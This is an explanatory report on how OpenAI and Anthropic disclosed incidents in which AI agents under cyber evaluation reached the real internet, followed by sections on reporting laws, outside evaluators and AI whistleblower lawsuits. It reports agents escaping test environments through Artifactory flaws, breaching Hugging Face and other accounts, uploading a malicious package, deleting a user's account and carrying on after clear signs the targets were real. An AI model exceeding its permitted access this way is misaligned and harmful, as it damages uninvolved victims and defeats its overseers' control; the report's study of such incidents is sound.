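OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the AI agents off the open internet, but they escaped through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They then looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face and broke into parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July.

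Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, is a good example of a first notice because it separates what the company knew from what it didn't. The company had itself detected an intrusion in which an AI agent reached some internal datasets and credentials. It had found no tampering with public models, but it was still checking whether customers' or partners' data was affected and did not know which model was behind the attack. It advised users to replace their access tokens, which they could do before those questions were answered.

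OpenAI did not yet know that it was responsible when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July an alert led its staff to the test, and the next day they asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials the agents had collected. OpenAI says that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident. By then Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI, according to Fortune (2026).

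OpenAI (2026) admitted its role on 21 July, under a headline about partnering with Hugging Face to address the incident. The admission was prompt but short on detail, and three days later *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described growing calls for a fuller explanation. Hugging Face supplied much of that explanation on 27 July in a technical timeline covering about 17,600 actions over four and a half days (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI followed the next day with seven bullet points, and *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two accounts.

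One of those bullet points revealed that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services, as Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read the other two. OpenAI did not name the services. In August it said that the agents had also taken over a customer's application hosted by the cloud company Modal. The agents did not compromise Modal's own platform. OpenAI still referred to another company only as "Organization 1".

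Hugging Face had to make corrections too. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it revised its account of how long the attack lasted and its description of the datasets, and on 30 July it clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's test.

OpenAI and two outside research groups published the full account in technical reports on 26 August, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Most importantly, the reports added what OpenAI had missed before the break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. That same day, agents used strangers' exposed tokens to create content on Hugging Face. On 27 June, an alert led responders to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, OpenAI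 found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. It took that copy of the program offline and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July, the day before agents got out again.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. In its July admission, the company correctly said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but it did not disclose that it had missed several chances to prevent the break-in.

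### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and found three incidents the next day. In each, Anthropic had told a Claude model that it had no internet access, but the test environment from the company Irregular was connected to the internet by mistake.

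One model attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's. Another uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three victims on Monday 27 July. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

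Anthropic then revised its account several times:

| Date | What Anthropic added or corrected |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Disclosed three incidents, the earliest from April, and called them closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment |
| 3 August | Corrected the name of the test in OpenAI's incident |
| 31 August | Said that the models' motivated reasoning and recklessness had also contributed |
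| 9 September | Disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and withdrew its July explanation of the models' behavior |
| 10 September | Corrected how long the malicious package was online (under an hour, not 90 minutes) and how many systems one model had entered (one, not several) |

Anthropic found the fourth incident after noticing in August, while collecting records for the nonprofit evaluator METR, that its first search had missed a set of transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as these four. It also described the damage in the April-to-July cases more fully. In July it had said that one model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September it added that the model had deleted a user's account and copied users' chat histories.

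The correction about the cause was the most significant. Anthropic had first said, based on what Claude had written in its reasoning, that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. But researchers later replayed parts of the run with Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded the package, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs, and explains that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

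That is a fair excuse for an incomplete search but a weaker one for the explanation, because Anthropic could have reported the break-ins on 30 July and said it did not yet know why the models had behaved this way. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) took roughly this approach by listing the questions that were still open.

Outsiders can also check OpenAI's account more easily than Anthropic's. Hugging Face had its own logs and published its own timeline, so OpenAI could not have played down the attack much without being contradicted. Anthropic has not named its victims, who may well prefer this, and at least two of them learned of the break-ins from Anthropic. The public has little to compare with Anthropic's account until METR finishes its investigation.

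### How long people waited

| Victim | Break-in | When the victim learned whose model it was | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | The break-in on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Holders of four accounts at other services | July | OpenAI gives no dates | 28 July |
| Anthropic's first three victims | April or later | 27 July for two, later for the third | 30 July |
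| Anthropic's fourth victim | January | By 9 September | 9 September |

Most of Anthropic's delay came before anyone at the company knew about the incidents. Once it found the first three, it took three days to contact the victims and six to tell the public. The fourth victim wasn't told for at least six months because nobody had noticed the incident in the transcripts.

### Saying something before the repair is finished

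A company can disclose that a flaw exists before it has finished repairing it. Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced flaws within about a week of reporting them to the vendor. It publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. One purpose is to alert companies that build the vendor's code into their own products, so that they can ask about the fix and prepare to pass it on.

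Such a notice can show attackers where to look. This hardly matters for a product like Android, since everyone already assumes that it contains undiscovered flaws. But if a program has only a few thousand lines of code, an attacker could search all of it with an AI model in an afternoon, and the notice would confirm that the search was worth paying for. This risk has grown since Project Zero introduced the notices. A sensible compromise would be to name large products at once and describe small ones only by type until a fix is ready. OpenAI did something similar in July, when it described Artifactory only by its function while the maker worked on a patch, then named it a week later.

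Readers can learn even less from the hashes in Anthropic's ledger, which are short fingerprints of documents the company has not yet published. A common method called SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a 64-character string that starts with 2cf24dba, but capitalising the "h" gives one that starts with 185f8db3. There is no practical way to work backwards from the string to the text, or to write a different text that gives the same string.

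If a finder changes even a comma before publishing the document, its hash will no longer match. A very short secret, such as a four-digit code, needs extra protection because a stranger could hash all 10,000 possible codes and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to the document before hashing prevents this.

A matching hash shows that the document existed when the finder published the hash, if someone else can confirm the date. It doesn't show that the finding is correct or serious, or that the finder told the vendor. It also doesn't show that the disclosure is complete. A company could publish a hundred hashes and reveal only the sixty documents that make it look good, although people could count the missing ones. A hash doesn't help someone who needs to know whether to change a password, so it can supplement an early notice but not replace it.

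### What companies must report by law

Governments have begun to require incident reports, but mostly for officials to read. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymized annual summaries from 2027 |
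| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after determining that a safety incident has occurred | Annual reports from a new state office |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they comply with the AI Act | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | Nothing routinely |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties in force since 11 September 2026 | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification | Makers must inform affected users; authorities can inform the public |

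Under the EU code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and connected devices to report severe incidents affecting their products' security and flaws that attackers are exploiting. In a case like the Hugging Face break-in, the duty to report the Artifactory flaws would fall on JFrog, which makes Artifactory, not on OpenAI for running the test. Even JFrog's duty is uncertain, because the law refers to exploitation by a "malicious actor", which may not describe an AI agent that has escaped from a test.

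None of these rules clearly required OpenAI to tell the public what happened. The break-in probably was not a critical safety incident under SB 53, since it injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage. It looks more like a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, which would have given OpenAI until 25 July to report it. But the AI Act largely excludes testing before a model goes on the market, and one of the two models was an internal prototype. So the public learned far more from the companies' voluntary statements, and from a victim that had kept good logs, than it would have from any of these laws.

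Anonymized summaries will help legislators see whether incidents are becoming more common, but a hospital won't be able to learn from them which developer keeps losing control of its models. The public may learn more from a lawsuit. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the state proves this, the public will have learned of most of those incidents from a court case. An employee who knows that a company has failed to report an incident may also be able to tell the authorities.

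### Who controls the account

A company that writes its own account chooses what to include, so OpenAI and Anthropic have invited outside evaluators to check their work. The evaluators' contracts determine how much they can tell the public.

Under earlier terms, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI did not use its review to change METR's conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary in October.

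CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes better terms at Anthropic. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Apollo Research is one of four groups OpenAI admitted in November, and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms Apollo has published for its four-month assessment.

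| Evaluator | Needs approval to publish | What the company can remove | Can the evaluator discuss what is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Agreed to publish only a broad summary | Sensitive information | No |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | No | Narrowly defined information | Yes, without revealing it |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | Yes | Anthropic can withhold approval | The announced terms do not say |
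| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November | No general veto | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Yes, including how it limits the conclusions |

The right to discuss redactions matters because a reader can make some use of a report that says "we saw evidence for this but may not show it". If the evaluator can't mention the gap, the reader doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

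Apollo's terms give it less freedom to publish what employees say. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work. But an employee who thinks managers ignored an alert is unlikely to say so if those managers will know about the meeting. OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication.

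Companies have secrets to protect, and an evaluator who works inside two competing laboratories could carry information from one to the other. That justifies removing source code or training methods from a report, but not the date on which staff first saw a warning.

Even generous publication rights are of limited use to investigators who don't have enough time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face incident and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or hard to understand. AI companies also choose their evaluators and can decline to invite a critical one back.

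The evaluator could publish a hash of its complete report on the day it delivers the report to the company. This would take almost no effort, and a court or regulator that later obtained the report could use the hash to check whether anyone had altered it since.

### A staged timetable

The timetable below draws on these cases and laws, but no government or company has adopted it. The timetable starts when staff have good evidence that their model has entered someone else's system, even if they are not yet certain.

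| Who hears | When | What they need | Reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Within 24 hours | What the model reached and which credentials to replace | Finding the right contact |
| Authorities | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | Known victims, likely scale, whether the danger continues | Confirming the basic facts |
| The public, first notice | Within 7 days, or at once if users must act | What happened, how many victims are known, what remains unknown, when the next update will come | Stopping the attack and letting victims secure their systems |
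| The public, full account | Within 60 days, with an update at least every four weeks | Causes, missed warnings, repairs, corrections to earlier statements | Searching all the records and letting outsiders check the findings |

A company should tell victims first, because they can reduce the harm and because a public notice may attract other attackers. If it can't reach a victim, as happened to Anthropic, it should ask a national cybersecurity agency or the victim's hosting provider for help, and should not delay the public notice for long. It should tell the authorities next, because they may know of other victims or be running a criminal investigation. For instance, Hugging Face's report to the FBI described an attacker that OpenAI could have identified.

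The first public notice should avoid explaining why the model acted as it did. An early explanation can easily be wrong, as Anthropic's July statement shows, and victims can replace their passwords without one. If a flaw has not been fixed, the company should not delay the notice, but it can leave out the method and publish a hash of the withheld section.

These limits are realistic. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, told the public a day later and published its full report after 37 days. It would have missed the seven-day limit by a day for at least one of the four other accounts, which its staff had found by 20 July. Anthropic would have been two days late in telling its first victims, partly because of a weekend, but on time with everything else. Outsiders cannot judge how it handled the fourth incident, because it has not said which day it found that incident.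 Its statement of 31 August still mentioned only three incidents.

A deadline that starts with discovery also gives a company some reason not to look for incidents. This timetable would not have helped the January victim, because Anthropic did not find the break-in until months later. Companies therefore need to check the records of risky tests soon after each run. Anthropic says it now has monitors that stop a test as soon as a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, so the deadline period would begin that same day.

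## How whistleblower protections have worked in practice

If a company dismisses an employee who reported an incident it had kept quiet, the employee must convince a court or agency that the report contributed to the dismissal. Courts have decided very little about AI workers so far. The best-known disputes either never led to a lawsuit or await a ruling, so most of the evidence about how well whistleblower laws protect people comes from older laws on financial fraud.

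### What an employee has to prove

According to a guide to US retaliation law published by Mondaq, a retaliation claim has three parts: the employee made a report that the law protects, the employer punished the employee, and the report was at least part of the reason.

A claim can fail on the first part before anyone considers the employer's motives. LawAI points out that this could happen under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. An employee responsible for managing critical risks needs only good faith to use the company's anonymous channel, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported worry, and whose name then leaks, may have no claim under SB 53 despite having used the channel correctly.

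Punishment is usually easier to show, because it includes bad reviews and exclusion from projects as well as dismissal. Halliburton, an oil services company, told an accountant's colleagues that he had reported the company to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and in 2014 a federal appeals court upheld an award of $30,000 to him.

The hardest part for an employee is proving that they were dismissed because of their report. Managers seldom write this down, so the employee has to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as good reviews before the report, a dismissal soon after it, or changes in the employer's stated reasons. The employer can usually offer an innocent explanation for each. Timing is especially weak evidence for safety staff because raising concerns is their job, so almost any dismissal will come soon after they have raised one.

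An earlier case against the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, shows how an employer can win. Michael Joyner, an anesthesiologist, claimed that Mayo had suspended him for his public comments about COVID-19. Mayo said it had suspended him for being rude to colleagues and outside partners. The jury rejected all his claims after a nine-day trial, according to Fox News' *Jury sides with Mayo Clinic in lawsuit from prominent doctor*. People who press an unwelcome point for months often annoy their colleagues, so an employer may have real complaints about their conduct to present to a jury.

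The outcome also depends on which law applies and where the case is heard. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud, divides the burden of proof as California's law does. The employee has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment, and the employer must then prove that it would have done the same anyway. The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Murray v. UBS* (2024) that a Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. By contrast, under the False Claims Act, which concerns fraud against the government, courts in the federal circuit that includes Minnesota have required workers to prove that the report was the only reason for the punishment.

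### Five disputes about AI

| Worker and employer | Who heard the concern | What the employer did | Legal claim | Court ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Colleagues, senior managers, board members | Dismissed him in April 2024, citing a leak | None known | None |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Microsoft, OpenAI, US senators, Washington State's attorney general, the Federal Trade Commission | Told him to delete a public letter; no known dismissal | None known | None |
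| Devin Kim, xAI | Managers, the legal department, Elon Musk | Dismissed him in September 2025, saying his project was not working out | California whistleblower and employment law | None reported |
| Robert Gruendel, Figure AI | The chief executive and chief engineer | Dismissed him in September 2025, citing a change in business direction (by his account) and later poor performance | California law on retaliation | None reported |
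| Traci Tamiko Eto, Mayo Clinic | Supervisors, the legal department | Cut her position in September 2025, citing a restructuring | False Claims Act, disability and medical leave laws | None; Mayo has asked the court to dismiss the case |

### When the employer says it was a leak

Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's safety research, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written a memo calling the company's security far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models. After a security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board, and OpenAI's human resources department gave him a warning. He said OpenAI later told him that the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI told The New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure.

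The leak OpenAI cited involved a different document, which set out ideas about safety planning. Aschenbrenner had sent it to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had removed sensitive material first and that colleagues often shared work this way. OpenAI considered some of the contents confidential.

An employer that dismisses someone for a leak can openly admit the reason, and the dispute is then over whether the law protected the disclosure. A memo to the board might qualify under some laws, but a document sent to friendly researchers generally does not. If Aschenbrenner had sued under a law like California's, the most useful evidence would have been how OpenAI treated other employees who sent similar documents outside the company. If OpenAI had taken no action against those employees, it would have struggled to prove that it would have fired him for the leak alone. The same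 comparison would help outsiders judge OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 for allegedly sharing confidential information, but only the company has the records.

The law in 2024 offered him little protection for his memo, because weak security is not necessarily illegal and California protected only reports of suspected lawbreaking. The pending federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover reports of a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, which is close to what he described.

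### An engineer who wrote to regulators

Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found in December 2023 that he could get around the safeguards on DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, which Microsoft used in its own products. Microsoft told him to report the problem to OpenAI. When he got no useful reply, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, and Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down. He did, then wrote to senators and Washington State's attorney general in January 2024, and to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board in March. According to CNBC, he warned that Microsoft's image tool produced violent and sexualized pictures even for harmless requests.

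OpenAI said it had investigated Jones's first report and found that his technique did not bypass its safety systems. Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had internal channels for them. Within days of the CNBC report, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts Jones had used.

Jones is the only one of the five who is not known to have lost his job. Microsoft may have decided that dismissing him would look bad, so his case does not show that the law protected him. None of the officials he wrote to appears to have announced any action, and the visible change came after journalists reported the story.

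### Kim's evidence against xAI

Kim's lawsuit, filed in a California state court on 9 June 2026, gives an unusually detailed account of a dismissal. According to *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), written by his law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, Kim complained in December 2024 that xAI gave AI safety too few resources. From January 2025 he warned that the chatbot Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons. In August 2025 he sent the legal department a report finding that Grok discriminated against some racial groups.

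On Friday 12 September Kim updated Musk on this work. On Monday Kim's supervisor, the xAI cofounder Jimmy Ba, dismissed him. Kim brought Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, into the meeting by phone, and Hendrycks said there was no basis for the decision. The complaint says that Hendrycks argued with Ba again that evening and told Kim that Ba had repeatedly changed his reason for the dismissal. xAI and its owner, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to questions about the suit, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*.

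If Hendrycks confirms this in court, Kim will have a witness who heard the explanations change, which most whistleblowers lack. xAI's lawyers will probably respond that Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks cofounded. They could also argue that Ba and Kim had an ordinary disagreement about priorities. The complaint partly supports this, since it describes Ba as openly hostile to safety work long before the dismissal.

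Kim must also show that he had reasonable cause to believe his employer was breaking a law, because SB 53 was not yet in force and he relies instead on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. He cites a federal ban on giving weapons instructions to people known to intend violence, consumer protection law, and a California provision against discrimination by AI that reads more like a statement of principle than a rule a company can break. Today, an employee with the same safety duties who gave a manager the same warning about biological weapons could instead try to rely on SB 53, which protects reports of catastrophic danger.

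### The suits against Figure AI and Mayo

Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, which builds humanoid robots. He says he warned the company's leaders that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door while malfunctioning. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he sued in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, claiming the company had fired him days after he raised concerns.

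In *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Thubron reports that Gruendel says Figure attributed his dismissal to a vague change in business direction. The company has since blamed poor performance and called his allegations false. Both explanations could be true, but a court may doubt an employer that mentions poor performance only after the employee sues. Gruendel also alleges that after he presented a safety plan to two prospective investors, Figure gutted it in the same month that it closed a large funding round. This could strengthen his case, because misleading investors is illegal even if no law covers the safety of humanoid robots.

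Eto led Mayo's efforts to comply with rules on AI. DHInsights' *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Mayo Clinic’s AI puts patient data, safety at risk* (2026) describes her main allegations, including gaps in patient privacy and a misleading study of MAYA, Mayo's AI assistant. She says the study team deleted bad results and used unapproved software in patient care. Ten other whistleblower reports allegedly accused staff of trying to hide a 67% error rate.

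Eto took her concerns to Mayo's legal department in February 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *Former Mayo Clinic research director sues system over alleged retaliation* says that Mayo put her on a performance plan in April, told her in September that it was cutting her position, and ended her employment on 1 December. She applied for 15 other jobs at Mayo and got one interview. Romero's *AI expert alleges Mayo Clinic fired her over compliance complaints* (2026) says that she had received a raise and thanks before the performance plan. According to MPR News' *Lawsuit alleges Mayo Clinic cuts corners with AI* (2026), she claims that an engineering director warned her of "marching orders" from her supervisor to get rid of her. Mayo says it follows the law and builds privacy and safety into its AI work, but does not comment on lawsuits.

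Eto's claims do not cite any AI law. Mayo receives federal research money and must certify that it follows the rules on patients' privacy and research ethics, so she can present violations of those rules as possible fraud against the government. This is a clever route for workers at hospitals and universities, but a worker at an AI company with no government contracts or grants could not use it.

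Eto also faces Minnesota's strict test of causation. She claims that Mayo punished her for her reports and violated her disability and medical leave rights. US courts let people plead alternative claims, but if a jury decided that Mayo had dismissed her partly because she took leave, her reporting would not be the only reason. The ten other reports could help either side. If the people who filed them kept their jobs, Mayo can argue that it tolerates criticism, though this would prove little if they reported anonymously.

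Mayo has asked the judge to dismiss the case, and the request was under review when Paubox reported it in *Mayo Clinic sued over AI privacy concerns*. In deciding such a request, a judge normally considers only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation, so a ruling for Eto would not establish that Mayo retaliated.

### No known test of the new AI laws

Nobody appears to have brought a public retaliation claim under SB 53 or the EU AI Act's whistleblower provisions, and no court or regulator is known to have enforced either. Kim and Gruendel lost their jobs before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the EU's protection for reports about the AI Act is only four months old.

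The Hugging Face break-in did not test SB 53 either, because the law did not cover it, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that California still has choices to make about how to implement the law.

A lack of lawsuits could mean that companies are obeying the law, that employees are too afraid to report, or that disputes end in confidential settlements. California's summary of reports, due in 2027, will not show how many employees faced retaliation.

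### Why few Sarbanes-Oxley complaints succeeded

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and many lawyers expected it to protect whistleblowers unusually well. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined every decision the US Labor Department made on whistleblower complaints under the act in the first three years. Investigators found for the employee in only 3.6% of cases. Employees who appealed to an administrative judge won 6.5% of the time.

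Later figures were no better. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2008 that the department had ruled for 17 of the 1,273 people who had complained since 2002 (1.3%) and dismissed 841 complaints.

These rates understate how many people gained something by complaining, because employers often settle strong cases and settlements do not count as wins. Filing a complaint also costs little, so some complaints will have been weak. More troublingly, Moberly found that the rate was low partly because officials interpreted the law's limits strictly, and sometimes wrongly. Many employees lost because officials decided that the law did not cover their employer or their report, without a full hearing on why the employer had dismissed them.

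SB 53 has many limits of this kind. A company could argue that the employee did not manage critical risks, that the feared harm would not reach 50 people, or that it would not happen in a single incident. If a court dismisses the case on one of these grounds, a favorable burden of proof does not help the employee.

Congress has strengthened Sarbanes-Oxley since Moberly's study by extending the deadline for complaints from 90 to 180 days and making clear that the law covers subsidiaries of listed companies. The law may also become more useful to AI workers as their employers sell shares to the public. It would protect an employee of a listed developer who reported that the company had deceived shareholders about a model's safety, but not one who reported only that the model was dangerous.

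### How long a case can last

Trevor Murray, the employee in the Supreme Court case, lost his job at the bank UBS in 2012 and won a jury verdict in 2017. In 2025, after he had won in the Supreme Court, an appeals court ordered a new trial because of a few words in the judge's jury instructions.

Most cases take less time, but few are resolved quickly. Veronica Nannis, a lawyer who handles False Claims Act cases, told DHInsights that suits like Eto's take two to three years "if they're fast". According to Bloomberg Law's *Workday Whistleblower Retaliation Case to Go to Trial in Oregon* (2026), David Raboin says the software company Workday dismissed him in 2023 for raising concerns about its duties as a federal contractor. He won the right to a trial only in January 2026.

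An employer can add years to a lawsuit by arguing that the case belongs in private arbitration. SpaceX dismissed eight engineers in 2022 after they circulated a letter criticizing Elon Musk's behavior. They sued in June 2024. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks* reports that an appeals court ruled in November 2026 that they could stay in open court. No court has yet examined whether SpaceX retaliated. The engineers avoided arbitration because a 2022 law exempts disputes involving sexual harassment. An engineer who had signed the same arbitration agreement and complained only about AI safety would not have that exemption.

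A model may be obsolete by the time a court decides whether a company unlawfully dismissed someone for warning about it. SB 53 lets a court order temporary relief much earlier. This could be the law's most useful remedy for employees with critical safety duties, but no AI worker is known to have obtained such an order.

### Rewards from the Securities and Exchange Commission

Whistleblowers don't have to prove retaliation to receive an award from the SEC. If their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, they can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. By September 2024 the agency had awarded over $2.2 billion to 444 people, including $279 million to one person in 2023.

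Most people who send the SEC a tip receive no award. In the year to September 2024, the SEC received about 25,000 tips and made awards to 47 people. These figures make a serious whistleblower's chances look worse than they are, because two people sent more than half of the tips and awards are usually for tips from earlier years. Even so, nobody could sensibly resign expecting an award.

A whistleblower can also stay anonymous by filing through a lawyer. Anonymity may protect whistleblowers better than a right to sue, since an employer needs to know who they are to retaliate.

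The program covers violations of securities law, so an AI worker would need to show, for instance, that the company had lied to investors about its safety tests. Someone who gave up $2 million in shares to make such a report would break even only if it led to penalties of roughly $7 million to $20 million, depending on the percentage awarded.

### What a court may not replace

Back pay is a poor measure of what an AI researcher can lose. Suppose a researcher earns $400,000 a year and has been promised $2 million in shares but not yet received them. The company dismisses the researcher, who loses the shares and finds an equally well-paid job three months later. Courts normally subtract earnings from a new job, so back pay would be $100,000. The federal bill would double this to $200,000, plus interest. Unless the court also compensated the researcher for the shares, the researcher would win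 the case but recover less than a tenth of the loss.

Kim's case may help to settle this point. He claims that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his shares from vesting, and that this broke its duty to deal fairly with him under his contract. A ruling for him would make California employers take lost equity more seriously. If the case settles, the question will probably remain open for other workers.

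Careers are harder to value. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and their managers often know each other. A rejected applicant rarely learns the reason, so it would be very difficult to prove that a former employer had warned other companies against hiring them. Some well-known dissenters have done well, including Kim and Aschenbrenner, who went on to found an investment fund. But people with money and good prospects are more likely to speak publicly. A junior engineer whose visa depends on the job takes a much greater risk.

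### Where insiders can get advice

Advice is most valuable before an employee reports anything, because reporting to the wrong recipient or in the wrong words can forfeit protection. The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs a service called Third Opinion, which puts insiders' questions to independent experts without asking for confidential information. For instance, a researcher could ask whether a certain kind of test is normal before a launch, without naming the company or the model. Psst, another nonprofit, lets technology workers store information in an encrypted "safe", where its lawyers can check whether several people have noticed the same problem. Finding such a match could make a report more credible and reduce the chance that one person bears all the blame.

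Some lawyers have also worked for AI insiders free of charge. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented signatories of the 2024 Right to Warn letter. In Britain, the charity Protect runs a free legal advice line that helps around 3,000 people a year from all industries. Staff at Google DeepMind in London would be able to use it.

No service for AI workers appears to have published how many people it has advised or what happened to them. The services have good reasons to withhold details, since the industry is small. But publishing totals would be safe and would help donors and lawmakers judge whether the services reach many insiders.

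Asking for advice can be risky. An employee can generally speak to a lawyer in confidence, but a technical expert or a safety organization may count as an unauthorized recipient, as the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October found. An insider who needs both legal and technical advice should speak to a lawyer first and let the lawyer decide what an expert needs to see.
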